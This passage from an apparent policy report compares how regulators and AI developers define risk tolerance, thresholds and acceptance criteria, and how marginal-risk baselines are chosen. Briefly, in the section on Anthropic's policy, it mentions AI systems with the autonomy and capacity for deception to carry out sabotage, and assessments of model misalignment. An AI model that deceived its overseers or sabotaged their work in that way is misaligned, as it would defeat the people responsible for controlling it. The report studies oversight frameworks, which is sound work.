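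The toolkit offers five example levels of appetite: averse, minimal, cautious, open and eager. It describes each level for nine kinds of risk, including legal, financial and security risks. At the averse level, a department has "zero appetite" for most of these, "no appetite" for financial loss and "no tolerance" for security risks. Nothing suggests that the change from "appetite" to "tolerance" has a purpose, and a department could swap the words without changing what its staff have to do.

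The examples for people and the environment contain a more serious inconsistency. An averse department has no appetite for projects with "a high chance" of affecting people's health or safety. A department with a minimal appetite would consider only essential projects with a low chance of doing so. Read literally, the minimal level rules out a project with a moderate chance of harm, but the averse level does not. This is probably a drafting error, since the averse level should be stricter. An eager department would consider projects with a high risk to people's well-being if the benefits were exceptional. The people at risk may not be the ones who benefit, which was the objection to using "appetite" for workplace injuries.

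Departments also have to translate between words and numbers. Staff score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A 4% chance of losing £2 million, an average loss of £80,000, scores 5 because the likelihood is in the lowest band and the impact in the highest. A 90% chance of losing £5,000, an average loss of £4,500, also scores 5. A cautious department wants little financial loss, but its staff cannot tell from the score alone which of these risks is within that appetite. The UK government advises departments to replace the examples with their own definitions, and warns that staff will struggle without clear and measurable levels.

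### The documents compared

| Document | Main term | Definition | Who sets the level | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk acceptance criteria, including tiers | Criteria for deciding whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable | The company, which must justify its choice to the AI Office | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |
| EU AI Act, Article 9(5) | Acceptable residual risk | None in the provision | Not stated; the provider, under the draft standard | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
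| prEN 18228 | Risk acceptability criteria | "Acceptable risk" and "tolerable risk" share one definition, based on society's values | The provider | Draft; voluntary once published |
| NIST framework | Risk tolerance | Readiness to bear risk in order to achieve objectives | The organisation, within any existing rules | Voluntary |
| Seoul commitments | Thresholds for intolerable risk | Left to each company | The company, with outside advice | Public promise |
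| UK toolkit | Risk appetite and risk tolerance | Neither defined in the main guidance; five example levels of appetite | The department's senior leaders | Guidance |

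## What do AI developers call their own limits?

Laws and codes mostly let AI developers decide how much risk is acceptable, so most of the limits are in the companies' own safety frameworks. Nearly all of these limits concern what a model can do. The companies call them "capability thresholds", "Critical Capability Levels" and, at times, "risk thresholds".

### Compute, capability and risk

Regulators often start with a compute threshold, an amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

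A company can forecast how much computation it will use before training begins, so this measure is useful for choosing which models to examine. Koessler and colleagues argue that it should not determine whether a company may release a model, because computation is a very imperfect proxy for danger. Suppose two developers each use 2 × 10²⁵ operations, but one removes everything about dangerous viruses from its training data. Both models exceed the EU's threshold, but a terrorist would learn much more about such viruses from the model trained on unfiltered data.

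A capability threshold is a better guide to danger because it depends on what the finished model can do, but it does not measure risk. Suppose two developers each have a model that can guide a novice through making a toxin. The first sells access to 50 vetted laboratories, and the second sells access to 100 million people, of whom 1 in 10 million would try to make the toxin. The first can probably expect no attempts, and the second about ten. Both models have crossed the same capability threshold, but the second could exceed a risk threshold that the first does not.

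In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely the harm was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because other obstacles may prevent the harm. It can also lead a company to accept more risk from one capability than from another without noticing. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set a risk threshold first and use it to help choose their capability thresholds. Companies would then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, which are easier to test.

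OpenAI's 2023 framework called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds". Koessler and colleagues suggest that OpenAI chose this name because it intended the thresholds to keep risk at an acceptable level. The name described the purpose of the thresholds, although they measured capabilities.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the heading "capability or usage threshold" in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still in force when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

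- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, and to use them.
- A model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- AI systems have enough access, autonomy and capacity for deception that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
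- AI systems can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. For now, Anthropic tests this only for AI research.

The word "usage" matters for the sabotage threshold because the threshold depends on how heavily people rely on a system and what that system can access. The same model might be above the threshold inside an AI company, where it helps to train its successors, and below it when it is used in a library catalogue.

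For each threshold, the policy lists Anthropic's own plans beside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. If a model can help novices with weapons, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its existing filters, access controls and security measures. The policy recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

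Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers do not. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, thinks it is better on balance for a company to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. But its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* expresses concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

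The policy does not state a maximum probability of harm. Suppose small teams have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Two careful readers could disagree about whether an increase to 1.2 in 1,000 makes them "significantly more likely" to cause one.

Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months that assesses the risk remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it, rather than comparing the risk with a fixed figure. The contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the conclusions in words. Expected harm from known misalignment (goals or behaviour the developers did not intend) is "low", and severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether to proceed. If their case depends heavily on the risks that competitors' models already pose, the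 board and a separate governing body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve. In ISO's vocabulary, this procedure is closer to risk acceptance than to a tolerance fixed in advance.

Anthropic has also changed the meaning of its best-known label, "AI Safety Level" (ASL). The term originally referred to both models and safeguards, but since October 2024 it has referred only to groups of safeguards. Anthropic now uses the levels to describe the protections on existing models and no longer uses them to define what future models will need. ASL-3 is therefore a level of protection, although it sounds like a tier of risk.

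### A threshold that no model had crossed

The threshold for automated research can depend on the pace of AI progress as well as on a model's abilities. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers it met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and this seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if developers normally achieve a ninefold gain in a year, they would have to achieve an 81-fold gain.

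On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the filing, Anthropic had stated in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

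The difference affects whether Anthropic must obtain an external review. Under the policy, a model that crosses this threshold is "highly capable", and the company must obtain an external review of any risk report that covers such a model and omits important information. A finding about the company's rate of progress does not obviously make any particular model "highly capable". It also does not show how likely a catastrophe is, since faster research could produce better safeguards as well as more dangerous models.

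### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.AI

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, covers twelve companies' frameworks as they stood before February 2026. The table gives the terms the paper found at three of the companies.

| Developer | Named level | What the level measures | What it triggers | Maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical | Capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks and AI self-improvement | Security and safeguards at High; a commitment to "halt further development" at Critical | Defines severe harm but gives no probability |
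| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level | Capabilities that bring a "heightened risk of severe harm" | A recommended level of security, and safeguards the company "may" use | Neither "heightened risk" nor "severe harm" has a definition |
| Meta | Levels including Critical | Whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Access for only a few experts at Critical; a halt to development if safeguards fail | Lists outcomes to prevent but gives no probability |

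The word "critical" therefore means different things at different companies. At OpenAI it is the higher of two levels. Google DeepMind mostly has a single level for each danger and calls every level critical. A model that reaches one of Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels might reach only High, the lower level, at OpenAI.

OpenAI's levels can be specific. One of its thresholds for AI self-improvement is a full generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It does not make clear what chance of such harm it would accept.

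Google DeepMind uses the term "acceptance criteria". It describes its misalignment levels as exploratory, so it does not link them to "explicit risk acceptance criteria". This implies that its other levels do have such criteria, although the evaluation found no clear statement of how much risk the company would accept.

Meta starts with the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, then describes scenarios that could lead to them and the capabilities those scenarios would require. Its limit depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" such a scenario, and therefore on what is already available. If criminals can already run the same fraud with a competitor's model, a new Meta model with the same ability may not cross the limit, even if it leads to many more victims.

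Chinese developers have been slower to publish frameworks. When SaferAI made its assessment, Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published frameworks. Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, had signed the commitments but had not published a framework. In its 2026 framework for open-weight models, "risk threshold" has two senses, one of which is a level of capability, as in OpenAI's 2023 framework.

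### What a "Critical" rating means

OpenAI has rated its models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute announced that its own results supported the rating. According to the abstract of the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use with safeguards on.

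The rating means that, without those safeguards, the models have cyber capabilities at OpenAI's highest level. Independent support for the rating is valuable because a company has commercial reasons to rate its own models too low.

The rating does not measure residual risk. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a Critical model for an attack that would cause $1 billion in damage. If the safeguards stop 99.9% of them, one attacker a year gets through on average, and the average damage is $1 billion a year. If the safeguards stop 99.99%, one gets through every ten years on average, and the average damage is $100 million a year. The model's rating is the same in both cases.

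Two people could agree with the institute that the rating is correct and still disagree about whether either figure is acceptable. One might accept $100 million a year in expected damage because the same model helps companies repair their software, while the other might reject it because the victims never agreed to the risk.

In the OpenAI framework that SaferAI assessed, a Critical rating came with a commitment to halt development, but SaferAI treats this as a rule for cases where safeguards are inadequate. The rating alone therefore doesn't mean that nobody should use the model, though the word "critical" can suggest it. SaferAI also found that OpenAI had described the necessary security measures in detail for High but not for Critical, so an outsider who knows that a model is Critical cannot work out whether its safeguards are good enough.

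### From a tolerance to a test score

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and colleagues, proposes a way to connect capability levels to a stated amount of risk. The steps are easiest to follow with invented figures for cyberattacks:

1. The developer sets a risk tolerance. For example, there may be no more than a 1% chance a year that criminals use its model to cause $500 million in damage.
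2. It builds a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to the harm and estimates the probability of each. Suppose experts expect 20 criminal groups to try each year. They estimate that a model able to solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks would give each group a 0.5% chance of success. If the groups act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%.
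3. It chooses a key risk indicator, a measurable signal that stands in for the risk, and sets a threshold for it. Here the indicator is the score on the hacking tasks and the threshold is 60%.
4. It chooses a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work, and sets a threshold for that too. If the safeguards stop 18 of the 20 groups, the chance of a successful attack falls to 1 − 0.995², just under 1%. The safeguards must therefore stop at least 90% of the groups.

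The developer now has a testable rule. If the model's score reaches 60%, the safeguards must stop at least 90% of attackers. If the safeguards can't do that, the developer must pause development until they can.

Any two of the three quantities determine the third. If the developer lowered its tolerance to 0.5%, only one group could get through, so the safeguards would have to stop 95% of groups. They would also have to stop 95% if a better model doubled each group's chance of success and the tolerance stayed at 1%. A developer that could never stop more than 90% would have to limit the model's capabilities instead. Campos and colleagues think this is often the case, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks.

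Some indicators track conditions outside the company, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime. A developer that tracked only its own test scores would miss an increase from 20 to 40 in the number of criminal groups using these models, even though that increase would roughly double the risk from an unchanged model.

When severity is hard to express in money or deaths, the proposal allows a tolerance that combines a described event with a probability. Its example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

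Campos and colleagues use "risk tolerance" to mean much the same as Koessler and colleagues' "risk threshold", and once give "risk thresholds" in brackets as an equivalent. The main threshold for a key risk indicator is usually a capability threshold. The complete rule, which includes both the test score and the required safeguards, is a risk acceptance criterion.

The weak point is the risk model. If each group's real chance of success were 5% instead of 0.5%, safeguards that stopped 90% of the groups would leave a risk of 9.75%, almost ten times the tolerance. The proposal acknowledges that linking capabilities to risk remains difficult. Koessler and colleagues would let such estimates inform a decision without determining it, whereas Campos and colleagues require a halt if the safeguards miss their target. Even poor estimates are useful, though, because critics can challenge a specific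 assumption, such as the 20 criminal groups, more easily than a promise to prevent "severe" harm.

### Scoring companies on their risk tolerance

SaferAI turned this proposal into a marking scheme. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the twelve companies on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Within each area, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. Scores run from 0%, for a subject the framework never mentions, to 100%. A company that says it "will" pause development scores higher than one that says it "may consider" doing so.

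Anthropic had the highest total score, 34%, for a version of its policy that it has since replaced. OpenAI scored 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the group would have scored 54%.

Setting a risk tolerance is one part of the analysis and evaluation area. Scores were based on whether a company described the most risk it would accept, expressed that limit in figures, and had a process for choosing it that included outside advice. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, while the other nine companies, including Anthropic, scored below 10%. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity or documented how it had chosen that tolerance.

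The researchers argue that a company without a stated tolerance still has an implicit one. If it releases a model once its filters stop 99% of dangerous requests, it has accepted whatever harm the remaining 1% will do. They also see capability thresholds as signs of how much risk a company is prepared to take. An explicit tolerance would also make it easier to notice when a company relaxes its standards. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, released in August 2025, did not. By then, its Grok 4 model had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

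The study marks companies on a term that most of them do not use. Its criteria come from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, and three people worked on both papers. A low score for "setting a risk tolerance" might therefore partly reflect a difference in wording between the company and SaferAI.

The detailed scores show that much of this objection is mistaken, because the researchers gave credit for content under other names. Meta received 75% for describing a tolerance in words because it lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent", and xAI received 50% for a limit of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If anything, the researchers were generous, because both companies describe how bad an outcome would be without stating what chance of it they would accept, which is a gap whatever they call their limits.

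The objection is stronger when it concerns the type of limit. Anthropic's weighing of benefits against risk could be a demanding acceptance criterion if applied strictly, and so could an ALARP rule. Neither sets a fixed maximum, so a company relying on either would score lower for lacking a tolerance. The scores are therefore good evidence that companies rarely state a maximum risk, but weaker evidence of which company is most careful.

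The researchers acknowledge other limits to the study. They read only the frameworks, so a company with strong but unpublished practices would score badly. They also scored whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company could earn marks for a clear capability threshold that is far too high to prevent harm. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall.

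### A template in the EU's terms

In its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tries to write a framework in the vocabulary of the EU's Code of Practice. METR wrote it from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer and lets anyone copy it. The November 2025 version marks which passages come from the Code, which come from SB 53, a Californian law, and which come from neither.

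The template defines its risk tiers by capability, as the Code requires. A model reaches the lower tier for cyberattacks if it can solve problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours, with a 50% success rate, and the upper tier if it can do the same with 40-hour problems. Before selling access to a lower-tier model, the developer must check the identity of anyone who wants its advanced hacking abilities and monitor for misuse. At the upper tier, the developer must restrict those abilities to thoroughly vetted users and protect the model against theft by sophisticated state-level attackers.

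As under the Code, the developer decides in a separate step whether the risk is acceptable, and the template sets no maximum probability for that decision. For a model's overall risk, the template offers several approaches, including the 10% example from Campos and colleagues.

Some of the Code's requirements were hard to fill in. METR left the tier for harmful manipulation blank and noted that the developer should define a measurable one. For biological and chemical weapons, METR presumes that a model has reached the tier if it performs about as well on certain tests as three named models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those companies had decided, as a precaution, that their models might have reached a similar level. The tier therefore depends on how cautious three competitors were, rather than on an estimate of how many people might die.

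The template also keeps a phrase from the Code's third draft. It calls the lower cyber tier an "unacceptable systemic risk tier", even though it allows a developer to sell a model in that tier with suitable safeguards.

The same list must also satisfy California's law, which refers to "thresholds" for dangerous capabilities and allows "multiple-tiered thresholds". METR cites this passage beside its heading "Risk tiers", so it evidently considers the Californian thresholds and the European tiers compatible. METR adds that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

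METR's revisions show that a new term can refer to the same limit. METR called the eight-hour test for cyberattacks a "threshold" in August 2025 and a "tier" in November. The tier for automated AI research kept its name, but the length of the tasks a model must complete to reach it rose from eight hours to 40.

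## Does the ambiguity make regulators and developers misunderstand each other?

METR's change from "threshold" to "tier" should not mislead anyone who reads its template, because the eight-hour test appears beside both names. A regulator is more likely to misunderstand a developer who calls a risk "acceptable" or "within tolerance" without giving details, because the regulator then has to guess what the developer measured.

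### Five ways to misread a sentence about risk

The developer's sentences in this table are invented. A regulator could reasonably read each of them in two ways.

| What is unclear | Developer's sentence | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose tolerance | "The remaining risk is within our risk tolerance." | The company can live with the likely lawsuits and lost customers. | Society would put up with the likely harm. |
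| Before or after safety measures | "The model poses a low risk of cyberattacks." | The model is bad at hacking. | The model is good at hacking, but filters block most harmful requests. |
| One model or all models | "We keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 a year." | Each model stays below that figure. | All the models together stay below it. |
| Total risk or added risk | "The biological risk from our model is very low." | An attack with the model's help is very unlikely. | Such an attack may be quite likely, but the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. |
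| Binding limit or description | "We keep risks within tolerable levels." | The company will withdraw a model that exceeds a set level. | The company thinks its current safeguards are good enough. |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes safety frameworks as a way of keeping risks "within tolerable levels". The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The phrase does not specify who tolerates the risks or what a company must do if they rise.

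"The risk from our models is acceptable" is ambiguous on all five questions. Each question has two answers, so the sentence has 32 possible readings.

Regulators need to know a model's risk both with and without its safeguards, so it matters which of the two a statement refers to. A regulator deciding how well a company must protect a model from theft needs to know what a thief could do after removing the filters, while one deciding whether the public may use the model needs to know the risk with the filters on. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five developers' frameworks with international standards in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*. They note that Guide 51 calls for evaluating a risk both before and after safety measures, and that few developers clearly separate the two, although Microsoft does.

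Outsiders have described the same thresholds in different ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) interprets Anthropic's capability thresholds at the time as the most risk that the company considered acceptable under its existing safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) treats capability thresholds as triggers for more safeguards, and uses a separate "acceptable training or deployment threshold" to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. These accounts are compatible, but a regulator who overlooked the words "under its existing safeguards" would conclude that a model past the threshold was unacceptable, when the company meant only that the model needed more safeguards.

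The number of models also matters, because ten models that each meet a limit can together pose almost ten times the risk. A company also has to combine different kinds of risk, and Ziosi and colleagues report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers' frameworks often don't state explicitly how they do this. It is unclear, for example, whether one unacceptable risk makes a whole model unacceptable. Some established methods let a lower risk of one kind offset a higher risk of another, so a developer might accept a greater risk of cyberattacks because it had reduced the risk of biological attacks. A regulator who assumed that every risk had to pass separately would misunderstand that developer's overall verdict.

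### Marginal risk and its baselines

Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a model and the risk in some baseline situation without it. Suppose there would be a 1% chance a year of a major attack on a power grid if no AI models existed. Existing models raise this to 3%, and a new model would raise it to 3.2%. The new model's developer could truthfully report any of these figures:

- The total risk is 3.2%.
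- The added risk is 2.2 percentage points, compared with a world without AI.
- The added risk is 0.2 percentage points, compared with the models already available.

A regulator who sees only "0.2 percentage points" might think that AI has made the power grid slightly less safe, when it has more than tripled the risk.

Koessler and colleagues think marginal risk is usually the better measure where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. They recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, because the same percentage increase means many more deaths when the danger is common, like heart attacks, than when it is rare, like shark attacks. They also warn that the right baseline is often unclear. If companies included the models they expected competitors to release in the baseline, each might behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

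For some dangers, the total risk and the risk added by AI are the same. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the baseline risk of a misuse scenario from past incidents, statistics and expert advice, then calculates how much language models add. It notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline. That risk would not exist without AI, so all of it counts as added risk.

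*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* says that developers do not consistently make clear which baseline they use when they report marginal risk. A "pre-AI" baseline might include only the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. A post-AI baseline moves as new models are released, so the total risk can rise unnoticed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that this growth could be exponential.

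The choice of baseline can affect which safeguards a company uses. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that 13 organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of them, including OpenAI and Meta, indicated that they considered risk relative to competitors' models. Under OpenAI's framework at the time, the company could weaken its safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change did not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and remain better protected than the other developer.

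These conditions are stricter than a simple promise to keep marginal risk low, but they are hard to apply. A company may not know how capable a competitor's model is or what hidden safeguards it has. Even if it knew both, weaker safeguards could do more harm than the company expects. Williams and colleagues point out that a terrorist might not have heard of the competitor's model, or might use the two models together for something neither could do alone. Some harms also depend on the number of users. If a competitor's chatbot gives dangerous health advice, a second chatbot that does the same will reach more patients.

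Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning with a legal problem about asbestos. A worker spends time in five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mining company can argue that the worker would have become ill without its mine, so its marginal contribution was zero. Some courts would still hold every company liable. An AI developer that calls its risk "low" might be making the mining companies' argument, and a regulator could not tell this from the word alone.

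In a discussion under the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs*, a critic objects that the concept of marginal risk justifies unacceptable risk-taking. The critic argues that with only three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A reply gives the example of three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is then 99.2%. With two developers it would be 96%, so the third adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirty-first of the total. The arithmetic is right, but the example supports the critic's worry, because it shows that each developer's marginal risk can look small when the total risk is already extremely high.

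Relying only on total risk also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a developer held to a fixed historical standard could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards, and the public might be no safer. The Forum acknowledges that the alternative can lead to "risk creep", a gradual rise in total risk, and regards the choice of baseline as unresolved. For openly released models, Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with any baseline. They add that even a good comparison at release could become outdated, because users can later modify the model and weaken its safety training.

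### Do outsiders struggle to interpret developers' choices?

*Open Problems* states most directly that the ambiguity causes misunderstanding between regulators and developers. Ziosi and colleagues find that some developers use capability thresholds as tripwires, which lead to decisions such as "do not release", while others use them as ladders, on which each step requires stronger safeguards. Many developers also omit the safety margins that regulatory documents require. The paper concludes that these inconsistencies make it hard for regulators, security professionals and users to understand the risks and the developers' choices.

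They attribute the unevenness to poor implementation, not to a lack of scientific consensus, and suggest that consistent criteria like those in aviation could help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that frameworks differ in how they define tiers and thresholds, and in how often companies test their models.

This is good evidence that the frameworks are hard to compare. It is weaker evidence of misunderstanding, because *Open Problems* is a literature review and did not test what regulators understood. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* reaches similar conclusions, but it has the same lead author and many of the same contributors, so it is not independent confirmation.

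The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice renamed the "risk evaluation" step, which is a clearer sign of confusion. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues also warn that readers can easily confuse "risk evaluation" with the "model evaluations" that developers run. A regulator who asked for a "risk evaluation" could receive a list of test scores with no judgement about whether the risk was acceptable.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) provides some evidence from its readers. Public comments showed confusion about related terms such as "frontier AI" and "foundation models", and some addressed jargon such as "marginal risk". Other commenters appreciated the fine distinctions. Commenters are not a representative sample, and their confusion was mostly about names for the technology, not limits on risk.

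### A summary that mixes the terms

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a summary of the EU Code in July 2025. Under a heading about "risk tiers", CSET writes that companies must compare their risk estimates with "risk acceptance criteria". In the next sentence, it calls these criteria "risk tiers". In the one after that, it refers to stakeholders' "risk tolerance", companies' "acceptance thresholds" and companies' "level of tolerance".

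Readers will still understand most of the meaning. They will see that each company chooses its own limit before deciding whether to release a model, and that this is meant to stop it from relaxing the limit at the last minute. They can also follow the change from stakeholders' tolerance to companies' tolerance, because each mention of tolerance in the summary includes whose it is.

The Code allows criteria other than tiers for some risks, but the summary treats criteria and tiers as the same thing. A company that relied on the summary might invent capability tiers for a risk they do not suit.

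A more serious problem is that the summary has companies compare an estimate of risk with tiers based on capabilities. Suppose a company estimates a 2% chance of a cyberattack that causes €1 billion in damage, and its third tier begins when a model can break into a well-defended network. The company cannot tell from the 2% whether its model is in that tier. It has to test the model, then consider the estimate separately when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Using the terms interchangeably hides this difference between capability and risk.

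The summary is for general readers, and a company's lawyers would check the Code itself. The summary shows that a knowledgeable writer can use the terms loosely and still explain the main idea, but a reader who needs to apply the rules could make a mistake.

### How professionals understand the terms

No published survey or experiment appears to have tested whether AI developers and regulators understand these terms the same way. The closest evidence comes from other fields.

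In *Risk Management Terms*, Kamiya, Shi and colleagues (2007) asked risk professionals in North America to define "risk appetite" and several kinds of risk in their own words. They contacted risk managers at large companies and emailed 2,795 members of an actuaries' group. They received 98 usable responses, but only 14 people defined risk appetite. Seven of the eight risk managers described it in terms of insurable losses, such as damage from a fire. Five of the six actuaries described a trade-off between risk and return.

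This resembles the difference between the safety and corporate traditions, since one group thought about harm and the other about accepting harm in exchange for gain. But fourteen people are too few to establish a general pattern. Nearly all the actuaries worked in insurance and the risk managers did not, so the difference could be due to industry rather than profession.

The 41 people who answered the question about credit risk disagreed about whose risk the term describes. Most defined it as the risk that someone else would fail to pay them. But four of the ten respondents who worked outside insurance referred only to their own organisation's finances, such as its inability to pay its debts or a cut in its credit rating. Two managers could therefore agree that "credit risk is low" while one was thinking about the customers' finances and the other about the company's.

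Kamiya and colleagues did not test whether such differences cause problems when people work together, but recommended that future researchers do so. In *A Ball of Confusion*, Vincent Tophoff argues that many risk professionals are unsure what terms such as "risk appetite" mean and that the many definitions cause unnecessary confusion. His article is an informed opinion and offers no measurements.

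Financial advisers in the United States and elsewhere have a legal duty to know their clients' risk tolerance. Kitces writes in *The pitfalls of assessing clients’ risk tolerance* that regulators give little guidance on how to assess it, and that regulators, academics and advisers disagree about which factors it includes. Citing a survey by PlanPlus, which sells financial planning software, he links this to a lack of good questionnaires. An adviser could comply with the rule by asking how a client feels about losses, without asking whether the client could afford them.

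A study of freelancers is closer to the situation of a developer reading a regulator's rule. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) compared what clients' policies on AI allowed with what workers thought they allowed. The largest differences came from intermediate policies, such as permission to use AI "for minor tasks". Clients who banned AI also expected workers who broke the ban to disclose this in some way, but workers often saw the ban as a reason not to.

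"Minor" is vague in the same way as "acceptable" or "low", so developers and regulators may well have similar difficulties. But unlike most freelancers and their clients, AI companies have lawyers and repeated contact with regulators, so they have more chances to discover a misunderstanding before it causes harm.

### The case that vocabulary is not the main problem

Each document can define its own terms. A reader of the EU Code can look up "systemic risk acceptance criteria" in its glossary, and it matters little if another organisation calls them something else. Companies also give the AI Office a detailed explanation of why they consider their models' risks acceptable, so it can judge the reasoning without relying on the label.

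This defence works only if the definition exists and covers the point in doubt. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) gives an example with a different term, "alignment". The EU's AI Act refers to AI's "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing between the word's various meanings. In the paper's hypothetical case, policymakers require an alignment audit but have no clear basis for choosing between tests for demographic bias and tests of whether a model can copy itself. An undefined word could therefore lead people to run the wrong test.

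A better objection is that many statements about AI risk are vague because nobody has estimated the risk well. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls rigorous risk modelling the "cornerstone" of managing AI risk. *Open Problems* finds little research that states explicit measures of AI risk, and some studies give evaluation scores with little or no explanation of how they were derived. A company that does not know whether its model has a 0.01% or a 1% chance of causing a disaster will not find out by agreeing on what "tolerance" means.

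Disagreement about values would remain too. Like the chlorine firm and its neighbours, a developer and a regulator could understand each other fully and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that deciding how to weigh risks against benefits requires public discussion and input from a wide range of people.

Still, vague language makes these deeper problems easier to miss. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises one developer for promising to bring risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level, words it considers "vague and discretionary". If the developer had to state the highest chance of harm it would accept, it would have to admit that it had no figure. A company may also choose an unclear phrase deliberately, to keep its options open, and the regulator may know this, in which case neither has misunderstood the other.

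Differences between companies can also be useful while the field is young. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues observe that new fields commonly develop their own practices and terms. AI developers have introduced methods that general risk standards rarely include, such as a quick test that triggers a fuller assessment if a model shows early signs of danger. ISO reviews its standards only every five years, so a standard written too early could spread a poor method and be slow to change.

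That is a reason to let companies try different methods, but not to let them use the same word for different things. Two hospitals can test different fever treatments and still both measure temperature in degrees Celsius. If they used different scales without labelling them, nobody could tell which treatment worked better.

### Shared vocabularies and tables of equivalents

ISO 31073 already offers a shared vocabulary, and *Open Problems* follows it. Using that vocabulary would settle some disputes, such as the meaning of "risk evaluation". But ISO 31073 has no entry for "risk acceptance criteria" or "risk tier", and a developer could use every ISO term correctly and still not state its baseline. Defining "marginal risk" would not fix that omission unless the definition required developers to name the baseline each time.

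A table of equivalents lets each side keep its own language. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* contains most of what such a table would need. The last column here lists differences that a translator could overlook:

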